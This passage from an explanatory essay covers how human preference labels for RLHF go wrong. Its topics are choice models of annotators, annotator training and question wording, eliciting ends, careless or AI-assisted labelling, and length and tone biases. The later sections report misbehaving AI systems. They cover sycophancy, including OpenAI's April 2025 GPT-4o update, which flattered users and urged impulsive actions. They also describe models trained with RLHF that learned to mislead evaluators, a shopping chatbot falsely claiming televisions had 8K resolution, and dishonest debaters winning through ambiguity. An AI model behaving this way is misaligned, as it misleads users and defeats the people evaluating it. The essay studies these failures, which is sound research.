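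The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. But neither model predicted them well. A loss of 0.57 is equivalent to giving every actual choice a probability of about 57%, and 0.62 to about 54%. Some loss was unavoidable, because participants could call two clips the same, and even a perfect prediction for such a pair has a loss of 0.69.

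The researchers then learned reward functions from random portions of the labels. With about 18 to 90 labels, the regret model more often produced an agent that played almost perfectly, and with about 180 or more, both models always did. The researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial return model, because without them its agent did worse than one moving at random. In this game, then, the regret model needed fewer labels and less careful selection of pairs.

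Regret is much harder to use outside a small grid, because to calculate it the developer needs the value of the best policy under the reward function being learned, and that value changes at every step of training. Knox and colleagues approximated that value for the van, but in their later paper on advantages they describe doing the same for language models as an open research challenge.

### When the annotator is wrong about the world

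The regret model also assumes that annotators can recognize the best behavior. Marklund and Van Roy show what happens when they can't, using the treasure grid from the last section. Suppose the grid is a single row of six cells, with the robot in the second cell and a treasure worth 10 points in the sixth. The robot loses 1 point for each step. The annotator wrongly believes that a robot leaving the row on the left will reappear on the right, at the treasure.

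| Clip | Reward in the clip | What the annotator expects to follow | What would really follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step left | −1 | 9 | 5 |
| Two steps right | −2 | 8 | 8 |

The annotator thinks going left is worth 8 points in total and going right is worth 6, so they choose left about 88% of the time. A developer who applies the regret model with a correct map calculates 4 points for left and 6 for right. The model can then fit the labels only if the developer adds a reward for going left. The agent will walk into the wall to collect that reward, which the annotator never cared about.

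Marklund and Van Roy's alternative is to assume that annotators judge a clip by its bootstrapped return:

score = total reward in the clip + V(end)

V is the annotator's estimate of what will follow, whether or not it's correct. The developer learns the reward function and V together, as separate functions, then trains the agent on the reward function alone. In the example, the mistaken belief produces a V of 9 for the leftmost cell, and the reward function stays correct.

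The labels can separate the two functions because V cancels when two clips end in the same state. For example, if one clip reaches the treasure in two steps and another reaches it in four, the annotator's preference depends only on the two extra steps, whatever they believe about the walls.

Marklund and Van Roy base the model on two axioms:

- Some reward function expresses the annotator's preferences among complete futures, including uncertain ones.
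- The annotator has some picture of how events continue after a clip, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete future they imagine following it.

Their alignment theorem shows that if both axioms hold, some reward function and V together account for all the annotator's preferences between clips. In any such pair, the reward function alone gives the annotator's preferences among complete futures, so the developer doesn't need to know what the annotator believes.

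The theorem applies only if the annotator believes that whatever happens in a clip affects the future only temporarily. An annotator who thinks that one bad fall could permanently disable a man doesn't meet this condition.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the model on a five-by-five grid with two simulated annotators. Both wanted the robot to reach the same corner, but one believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. With short clips that ended in different places, the method needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, where rewards range from 0 to 1. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same cell.

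That is a lot of labels for 25 cells, and the remaining error could still matter. Rewards in the last section's three-state example run from −1 to 20, so an error of 0.1 on this scale is about 2 points. Overrating the intermediate state by about 1.2 points is enough to make an agent stay there forever.

The method also depends on how people form their preferences. If annotators judge the quality of decisions, as the regret model assumes, and have false beliefs, none of the three choice models reliably recovers their goals. The van study can't show which account is right in such cases, because the researchers taught everyone how the game worked. Nobody seems to have tested bootstrapped return on people who are mistaken about the environment.

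### Comparisons that reveal only the value function

Even with the correct choice model, a developer who asks the wrong questions can't identify the reward function. If reward depends only on the state where a step starts, as in Theorem 2 of Marklund and colleagues, one-step clips from the same start earn the same reward. Switching to bootstrapped return would correctly attribute the choices to V, but any reward function would then fit the labels equally well.

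The developer has to vary the starting point or the length of the clips. In the three-state example, one clip could show the agent moving from the common state to the intermediate state, and another could show it staying in the intermediate state. Both clips end in the same state, so V cancels and the annotator compares rewards of 0 and −1. The annotator should prefer the first clip about 73% of the time, which reveals that the intermediate state is slightly unpleasant in itself.

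Ordinary chatbot labels have a similar weakness. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and each response leads to a different conversation. The labels always reflect the sum of a response's own reward and the value of the conversation that follows, so the labels alone can't separate the two. This matters only if the developer wants to add up scores over a conversation, as the last section explained.

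Having annotators compare whole conversations could help separate means from ends. Suppose a woman whose father keeps falling gets the same good advice in two conversations, but the assistant asks her two questions first in one and ten in the other. The outcome should be about the same in both. If annotators prefer the shorter conversation, they probably don't value the questions as ends in themselves.

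### Training annotators to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Using the same delivery game, they keep the choice model and try to get people to follow it. They measure success partly by the share of labels that favor the clip with the better score under the model.

| What the researchers changed | Target model | People in treated and control groups | Matching labels, control → treated |
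|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score | partial return | 39 and 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% |
| Displayed the score | regret | 43 and 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people | partial return | 10 and 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% |
| Trained people | regret | 10 and 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, then switched games | partial return | 10 and 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% |
| Trained people, then switched games | regret | 10 and 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% |
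| Reworded the question | partial return | 9 and 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% |
| Reworded the question | regret | 9 and 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In the first experiment, the interface showed each clip's partial return or its regret, which it called the "opportunity cost". Participants followed these numbers fairly closely, although nobody told them to. A developer couldn't show annotators these numbers in practice, because calculating them requires the reward function that the labels are supposed to reveal.

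In the second, more practical experiment, the researchers taught people to work out either a clip's "score so far" or its "biggest possible final score", which takes the future into account. Participants practiced on 12 pairs with feedback, then judged 50 new pairs without help. Judging by the pay rates, the training roughly doubled the length of a session, from 15 minutes to half an hour.

Both kinds of training changed people's labels, but only training in regret led to better reward functions. Labels from people trained in partial return produced worse agents than the control group's labels, although Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in their conclusion that all the training helped. They attribute the poor performance to a shortage of pairs in which one clip reaches the destination early. Adding 50 artificial labels on such pairs improved the results, which supports their explanation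 and suggests that training annotators can't make up for badly chosen comparisons.

Participants also rated how much they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 among those trained in regret and 4.2 among those trained in partial return. People can evidently learn to ignore the future, but many think that's the wrong way to judge.

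### Fatigue in a new game

A developer would need to train annotators on a simple task and then have them judge a different one. The researchers tested this by training people on the van task and then asking them to compare clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return carried over to the new game, but training in regret had no effect on the labels.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game tired people out. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult), the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 on average, and the partial return group rated it at 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to calculate their score. These differences fit the explanation, but 2.4 is close to "very easy". The researchers also suggest that training had less room to help because the control group already followed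 regret on 73% of pairs. This explanation seems at least as plausible.

The regret group's labels fitted the regret model no better than the control group's, but they still led to better reward functions. With ten people in each group, this result may well be due to chance.

### Changing only the question

The simplest intervention was to reword the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" raised the share of labels matching partial return by about ten percentage points. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no clear difference to how well labels matched regret. Both rewordings reportedly led to somewhat better reward functions than the neutral question.

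The researchers then repeated the experiment in a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to a random location. Results now depended on luck as well as decisions, so they added a third target, a model that counts a clip's rewards and the change in the van's prospects, including changes due to luck. To encourage labels that matched this model, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The share of matching labels rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%. The question also significantly improved the fit of the regret model, which was not intended. The question about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%, though this could be due to chance.

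All these results warrant caution. The main significance tests treat each label as a separate observation, but one person's labels tend to resemble each other, and the training and wording experiments had only nine or ten people per group. The researchers also excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or for preferring a clip that ended in a collision with a sheep. They removed 33 of 60 people from the first wording experiment and 19 of 49 from the first training experiment. The training experiment lost nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

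Even so, regret matched the control groups' labels better than partial return did in all four experiments in the table. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to judge only what they saw in a clip, and the contractors still rewarded progress. Asking about immediate outcomes seems to reduce this tendency without removing it. A developer who can calculate regret will probably find it easier to adopt the regret model, which people already roughly follow, than to train annotators not to look ahead.

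Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting both labels based on partial return and labels based on regret, which together give more information about means and ends than either could alone. Labels based on partial return can show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and labels based on regret can show that buying a ticket is a mistake.

These participants all had the same simple goal because the researchers had told them what everything was worth. An annotator judging a chatbot has no "score so far" to calculate and must first decide what counts as an immediate good. Researchers using other methods ask annotators about that directly.

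### Asking why something matters

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney distinguishes fundamental objectives, which are a person's ends in a given decision, from means objectives. To tell them apart, Keeney repeatedly asks "Why is that important?" An objective is a means if the person answers by naming a further result, and it may be an end if they can only say that it simply matters.

Market researchers use a similar method called laddering. An interviewer starts with a concrete difference between two products, asks why it matters to the customer, and keeps asking until the answers move from features to consequences and then to values. Laddering suits preference labels well because an annotator has also just chosen between two different responses.

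One way to check the result comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who asks in *Principia Ethica* (1903) whether a thing would still be good if it existed entirely by itself. Taken literally, this test excludes anything valued for its history, such as Lincoln's pen. Annotators would probably find it easier to imagine that the expected benefit was missing, or had come about in some other way, and say whether they would still want the thing.

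Suppose the woman has asked about her father's falls. One response asks what happens just before he falls, another lists general safety tips, and an annotator prefers the first. An interviewer asks why the question matters. The annotator says it will lead to advice that fits him. Asked why that matters, she says he'll fall less often. She gives two reasons for caring about that: a fall would hurt him, and another bad one might force him out of his house. Asked why it matters that he stays there, she says he has said he wants to, and it's his life. Asked why that matters, she says it just does.

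The interviewer then tests the first and last links in the chain. He first asks whether she would still want the chatbot to ask how the falls happened if it already knew. She says no, so the question was only a means. He then asks whether anything would be lost by moving the father against his wishes to a care home she chose, if he would be just as safe and comfortable there. She says yes, so the father having a say is probably an end for her. Avoiding pain is probably another.

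The developer now has a reason not to reward each question the chatbot asks. Annotators could instead judge the finished conversation by whether the advice would reduce his falls and whether it respected his wishes. Reducing falls is still a means to avoiding pain, but it's much easier to judge from a transcript than how much pain he will eventually feel. Most chains of "why" questions involve this compromise, because an interviewer who keeps asking tends to arrive at an end like "a good life", which gives an annotator little help in comparing two responses. Keeney avoids this problem by looking for what is fundamental to the decision at hand, rather than to life as a whole.

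### Moral graphs

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes moral graph elicitation, a larger-scale attempt to find out what people care about. Each participant discusses with a chatbot how an AI system should respond to a difficult request. The chatbot helps them write a values card, which lists what they would pay attention to when making a good choice in that situation. The method is meant to capture considerations that matter in their own right, rather than rules or goals that serve some other purpose.

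Participants then compare cards written for the same situation and judge whether one value is wiser than another. In the example about the father, one card might focus on keeping an elderly parent safe, and another on understanding which risks he is willing to take. If enough participants think that a person who moved from the first value to the second would have become wiser, the resulting moral graph records the context, the two cards, and which one they considered wiser.

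The first trial, which OpenAI funded, had 500 participants chosen to represent the US population. According to *OpenAI x DFT*, the researchers chose divisive topics, such as how a chatbot should respond to someone asking for advice about an abortion. *new paper on aligning ai with human values*, a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The final graph seemed fair to 89% of participants, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top without anyone labeling them experts.

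These results are good evidence that people accept the process, which matters if their judgments are to have authority over a system. They are weaker evidence that the cards list ends rather than means. A participant can feel well represented by a card that lists a means, and can vote that one value is wiser than another without valuing either for its own sake.

### Which methods have trained a reward model

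| Method | Test with people | Reward function learned from the results |
|---|---|---|
| Regret model | 50 people in the van study | yes, in a small game |
| Bootstrapped return | none, only simulated annotators | yes, in a small grid |
| Displaying scores, training people or rewording the question | 9 to 43 people per group | yes, in small games, with mixed results |
| "Why" questions and laddering | long used in decision analysis and market research | no known test |
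| Moore's isolation test | a philosophical thought experiment | no known test |
| Moral graph elicitation | 500 people | none reported from the trial |

Methods that have been used to train reward functions have therefore been applied only where researchers already knew the right answer. None of the methods that deal with real human values have been shown to improve a reward model. A reasonable first experiment would be to randomly assign annotators to label conversations either as usual or after a few "why" questions. Researchers could then train an agent on each set of labels and check which agent repeats intermediate steps.

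### People who don't know their own ends

People who are asked for their ends may not know them. In a 1977 study, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Similarly, an annotator who prefers a response because it is longer could sincerely but mistakenly cite the father's independence as the reason.

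People also forget some of their own ends. In a 2008 study, Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Keeney asked people to list their objectives for an important decision and then showed them a longer list. Participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognized as their own, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of. Showing annotators a list after they have answered would help, but it could also plant ideas, as the suggestions in Blair and colleagues' reflective dialogue might.

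Choice models avoid part of this difficulty because a developer can infer an annotator's goal from their choices, so the annotator doesn't have to describe it. But the inference relies on the developer's assumption about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred goal may be wrong too, and the annotator has no chance to correct it.

Each method can at least check the other. The annotator in the example said she valued the chatbot's question only because it would lead to better advice. A developer could show her pairs of complete conversations with equally good advice, where one conversation contains more questions. If she keeps choosing the one with more questions, either her explanation was incomplete or she has come to associate questions with good advice. Asking her about those choices might reveal which, and it would take far fewer labels than inferring her goals from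 choices alone.

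## Errors from carelessness, surface cues and unseen consequences

An annotator who knows exactly what she wants from a chatbot can still pick the wrong response. She may have read it carelessly or been swayed by its confident tone, or its advice may turn out badly long after she labels it. Careless errors partly average out, but a confident tone or an overly optimistic promise can mislead many annotators in the same direction.

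### Catching careless annotators without an answer key

Developers often mix attention checks, which are comparisons with an obvious answer, into annotators' work. Passing these checks is weak evidence that an annotator will also catch factual errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowdworkers rated pairs of outputs such as news summaries and product descriptions. In some pairs, one output answered a different prompt, and raters scored it lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But factual errors, which a second group had marked, lowered the ratings far less than refusals to answer did. A rater can notice within seconds that a description is of the wrong product, but needs much longer to check its claims.

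Agreement scores are also a poor test of effort. Two annotators will agree if they both carelessly pick the longer response, and careful annotators often disagree when two responses are close in quality.

A company could instead have an expert relabel some of each annotator's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculate how much relabeling this would take. They assume that an annotator judges each pair carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Then

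chance of agreeing with the expert = (1 + c × η) / 2

where c measures how clear-cut the pairs are. It is 1 if every careful person would make the same choice, and 0.25 if careful people, including the expert, split 75 to 25. Even an ideal auditor who knew how opinion divides on every pair would need to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator on three of the four public datasets that Liu and colleagues examined. If each annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the company might as well hire the experts to do the labeling.

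Their alternative is to show annotators some pairs twice and compare the two labels:

chance of repeating the first label = (1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

Here δ is how often a careful annotator's second choice is no better than a coin flip. Differences of opinion between people don't affect the check, because it compares each annotator only with herself. The table compares an annotator who is always careful with one who guesses on a fifth of pairs. The last column allows a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other.

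| Check | Agreement if always careful | Agreement if guessing on a fifth | Checks needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, on pairs that split 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 60.0% | about 4,100 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.02 | 99.0% | 89.2% | about 60 |
| Repeats, δ = 0.64 | 68.0% | 64.4% | about 1,900 |

Liu and colleagues use a δ of 0.02 in their main simulations of pay. The last row instead assumes that careful people repeat 68% of their choices, as participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did after three days. If annotators of chatbot responses are that changeable, repeats are still better than experts on close pairs, but they are no longer cheap.

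### Paying for consistency

Liu and colleagues also use the repeats to set pay:

1. The company announces how pay will depend on the repeated pairs.
2. The annotator decides how careful to be, weighing the extra pay against the effort.
3. The company hides n repeats in the ordinary work and counts how many labels match.
4. It pays either a base wage plus a bonus for reaching a threshold, or a wage that rises steadily with the share that match.

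Each kind of pay falls short of an ideal in which the company can observe effort directly. Annotators dislike risk, so the company has to compensate them for the chance that bad luck will lower their pay, and this cost shrinks as the number of repeats, n, grows. With steadily rising pay, the shortfall is proportional to 1/n, so going from 100 repeats to 400 cuts it to a quarter. With a bonus, it is proportional to 1/√(n log n), and the same increase cuts it only to about 44%. No pay rule shrinks the shortfall at a faster rate than steadily rising pay.

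The proofs assume that an annotator is equally careful on every pair, that extra care gets no easier as quality rises, and that the company knows enough about the effort care takes to predict how the annotator will respond to each pay rule. The most doubtful assumption is that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer response will give matching answers every time a pair is repeated and collect the full wage without reading anything. Paying for matches makes this strategy more attractive. Repeats therefore look more useful for spotting people who guess than for setting wages, until an experiment with paid annotators shows that they don't adopt such a rule. Adding pairs in which the longer response is plainly worse would catch people who use the crudest rules.

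### Annotators who hand the task to a chatbot

An annotator could also paste both responses into a chatbot and copy its verdict. The labels would probably be quite consistent, and if several annotators used the same chatbot, they would also agree more often. The work would look good on both measures, even though the developer had collected a model's preferences instead of people's.

Estimates of how common AI use is among crowdworkers vary widely, partly because they measure different things. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from crowdworkers. Of the 100 with experience of such studies, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers, but this is weak evidence of how many workers use AI. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself. The paper also cites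 a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific said they used them to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in one Prolific study showed signs of possible AI use.

The most recent evidence points to lower numbers. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (October 2026) finds that few submissions are AI-assisted, but that those few are highly concentrated and routinely gain approval. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier surveys, since a person who sometimes uses AI may submit mostly unaided work. But if AI use is highly concentrated, a developer's project could still receive many AI-assisted submissions even when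 the average across projects is low.

These estimates mostly concern written answers, whereas annotators usually give a preference label by clicking. Researchers who noticed AI use most often cited a machine-like writing style and unusually fast completion. These signs are less useful for preference labels, because a click has no writing style and an annotator who waits for a chatbot's verdict need not be fast. Blocking copy-and-paste reduces AI use in written tasks but does not eliminate it, according to Velutharambath and colleagues. AI agents can also now operate a browser and complete a whole study on their own.

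How much it matters if annotators use chatbots depends on what the labels are for. A chatbot's help might improve a label about a child's safe dose of medicine, but it defeats the purpose of a survey of what people find funny.

### How a sensible shortcut becomes a bias

Conscientious annotators take shortcuts too, because checking an answer is slow and its style is visible at once. Most of these shortcuts make some sense, since longer answers often cover more, lists are easy to follow, and people who sound confident often know their subject. Psychologists have studied such habits for decades, but Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that researchers have rarely applied the findings to judgments of open-ended text.

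Training can make an annotator's shortcut less reliable. Suppose an annotator identifies the more accurate response by checking the facts on 30% of pairs. On the rest she picks the longer response, which is the more accurate one 60% of the time, so she is right on 72% of pairs overall. The reward model learns to favor length, and the system trained with it writes longer responses even when the extra text adds nothing. Once length is unrelated to accuracy, the same annotator is right on 65% of pairs. If padding becomes so common that the longer response is more accurate only 40% of the time, she is right on 58%.

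In a 2023 study, a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange began to write longer answers of lower quality. More recently, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave reward models for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset measurements of each response's length, toxicity and similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. The best model's ROC-AUC, a measure of how well scores separate preferred from rejected responses, reached 0.84, while every model without the measurements scored below 0.74. Each measurement had only a weak effect alone, so length was not the main thing annotators responded to. The improvement doesn't show whether the model learned what annotators value or learned their shortcuts more exactly.

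The evidence on formatting is weaker. Zhang and colleagues found that lists and headings are a common source of disagreement. This suggests that annotators care about formatting, but not that they care about it more than substance.

Tone clearly affects reward models' scores. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) studied an open-source reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF. Eloquent text scored 0.81 points higher than text that otherwise had the same features, compared with 2.09 points for harmless text. When the researchers rewrote responses in a more positive tone, the model's scores often matched human choices less well. An earlier version of the model, not trained on HH-RLHF, scored eloquent text 1.40 points higher, so the HH-RLHF labels had partly corrected an existing preference for eloquence.

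### Confident answers and hidden errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues tested how an answer's confidence affects the errors crowdworkers mark. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and crowdworkers marked the errors. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. By the researchers' count, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more.

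Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. This is weaker evidence of bias than the missed errors, since good answers may strike people as more assertive. However, the researchers who counted the missed errors knew what they were looking for.

Instructions can also cause too much hedging, as they may have done in InstructGPT's answer about the pumpkin. A developer who tells annotators to distrust confidence could get a system that avoids definite answers, so it seems better to have them check whether the confidence is justified.

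### Agreement with the user

Language models often tell users what they want to hear, which is called sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But annotators also tended to prefer more truthful responses, and no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

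They also wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and asked crowdworkers to choose between a response that corrected the user and a flattering one that agreed persuasively. The crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on human labels, scored the flattering response higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The researchers had selected the flattering responses for persuasiveness from thousands of attempts, so the test was harder than ordinary conversation.

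A Meta study from October 2026, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues), makes human labels look less to blame. It distinguishes agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong. An AI model graded how far each response agreed with the user in three datasets, including one from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two chatbots' answers.

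| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. In both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the difference was over 14 points when the user had made a valid factual claim. When the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, such as who was at fault in a quarrel, the difference was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, but 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. They suggest the setting may explain the contrast, because Arena voters pick whatever they personally like, while Community Alignment's annotators took part in a study of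 values.

A weak preference can also have a large effect after training. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF, a lead of 0.35 points under the Bradley-Terry model. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, as in the first section's example, full optimization multiplies the odds of the agreeable response by e^(0.35 / 0.1), or about 33. This figure is probably too high, because it assumes that agreement itself earned the whole lead, and agreeable responses may also have been better in other ways. Still, a small average difference in the labels does not show that the labels are harmless.

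The study's remedy is to check the balance of the data before training and give more weight to cases where the user is wrong and the annotator preferred a correction. Replacing annotators with an AI judge wouldn't remove the problem. In the study, a small model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when trained with judges whose criteria emphasized values such as supportiveness than when the criteria played those values down.

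### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows what can happen when ratings from ordinary users enter the reward. An update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

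The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI doesn't isolate the effect of the buttons.

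OpenAI's tests also failed to catch the problem. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, and automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response instead. Asking users whether they like a model can't reveal that it has learned to please them. Users may not notice the problem even when they look for it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

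None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to add one that does, and to let concerns from expert testers block a release even when user tests look good.

### Feedback after the outcome

Even a careful annotator sometimes can't judge a response, because its value depends on what happens next. The annotator has to guess the outcome, and the chatbot's advice can make that guess too optimistic. For example, if a chatbot tells a woman that her father will settle into a care home within a week, she will probably rate the conversation highly before she can find out whether he does.

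*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting feedback after showing the evaluator a simulated outcome. The main test used a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses one of three products or buys nothing. The chatbot can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. In one condition, it gave its preference as soon as it had decided what to buy. In the other, it first learned whether the purchase met the customer's needs. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons each for shopping and two similar tasks, recommending restaurants and advising on courses.

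Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the one trained on hindsight correctly said that none did.

A model supplied the training preferences, but the researchers then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, both before and after learning how their decision turned out. Benefit was −1 if they bought a product without the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought the cheapest suitable product.

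| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, judged by returns | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally, so ordinary preference labels could not have distinguished them. The benefit also extended to other subjects. On a set of hallucination tests, which measure how well a model avoids making things up, the hindsight model averaged 0.50, against 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the one trained on immediate feedback.

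Simulated hindsight works well here because a product either has a feature or doesn't. To do the same for the daughter, the developer would need to simulate her father's next few years. Liang and colleagues reply that the simulation can be inaccurate without encouraging deception, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. This answers the worry about false promises well, but a simulation that makes care homes look safer than they are will still bias every label toward care homes. Where real outcomes arrive quickly, asking users again a few weeks later would be safer.

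### More convincing without being more correct

Evaluators can be wrong even when they have all the information they need. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied programming problems and questions about long passages, both of which have definite answers. They trained small language models with a standard RLHF procedure, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

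Training raised people's approval rate for the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, but hardly made the answers more correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted the wrong answer 24 points more often after training for reading questions and 18 points more often for programs. Although nobody had trained the models to mislead, they had learned to argue better for whatever answer they gave and to avoid the kinds of mistakes that people usually look for.

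These evaluators were not careless. The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and earned twice as much for a correct judgment as for a wrong one. The ten programmers were students who knew the language well. The programming result needs a qualification because its training reward came from two simple automatic tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how their evaluators checked programs. The test results matched human judgments almost as well as human judgments matched each other.

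### Time, expertise and discussion

*Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), treats most ways of helping annotators as open questions. One is whether giving annotators more time per label is worth collecting fewer labels. The answer depends on whether annotators share their errors. If the errors are independent, a majority vote of three quick labels removes many of them, so tripling the time spent on one label is worthwhile only if it removes more. If everyone who reads quickly falls for the same persuasive argument, three quick labels are almost no better than one, and slower reading may be the only remedy, though even that may not be enough. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models learned from people who had judged arguments without a time limit, and evaluators still accepted far more wrong answers from a language model after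 it was trained with that reward model.

Experts help most with facts. They can recognize an unsafe dose without being misled by a confident tone, and OpenAI's testers sensed something about GPT-4o that its users had missed. But experts are expensive, and they have no special authority over taste or over how to weigh a father's wishes against his safety. As models improve, expertise also stops guaranteeing a correct judgment. UK AISI's questions are about this situation, where the model already knows more than the person judging it.

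Another proposal is to give more weight to labels that annotators are confident about, which helps when confidence tracks accuracy. In a 2010 experiment by Bahador Bahrami and colleagues, pairs of people who discussed what they had seen in a faint image did better than their more accurate member did alone, as long as the two were about equally good at the task. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators were often confident that wrong answers from a model trained with RLHF were right. In such cases, weighting by confidence would amplify the errors that matter most. A developer could first test annotators on the trained model's answers to problems with known solutions, and weight by confidence only if confident judgments are more accurate.

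Discussion can also improve judgments. In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues asked 5,180 people to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. The groups were independent, so one persuasive person could mislead only four others. It is unknown whether this carries over to preference labels. Judging a chatbot's argument is harder than estimating a height, and if the labels are supposed to show how opinion varies, discussion will hide some of the variation.

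### AI critics and over-reliance

An AI assistant can point out flaws that an annotator would miss. In a 2024 OpenAI study of errors in code, people working with a model trained to write critiques found about as many bugs as the model alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

Two AI systems can also argue opposite sides while a person judges. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that a single round of arguments did not help people answer hard reading questions. Longer debates have worked better. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) used human debaters, and judges were 84% accurate after a debate and 74% accurate after hearing from one adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) used AI debaters on disputed claims about COVID-19 and reported an advantage of about 10% over a single adviser, though judges who started out skeptical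 of mainstream views gained less. UK AISI notes that in OpenAI's earlier trials, dishonest debaters could win with ambiguous language or long arguments whose flaws were hard to find.

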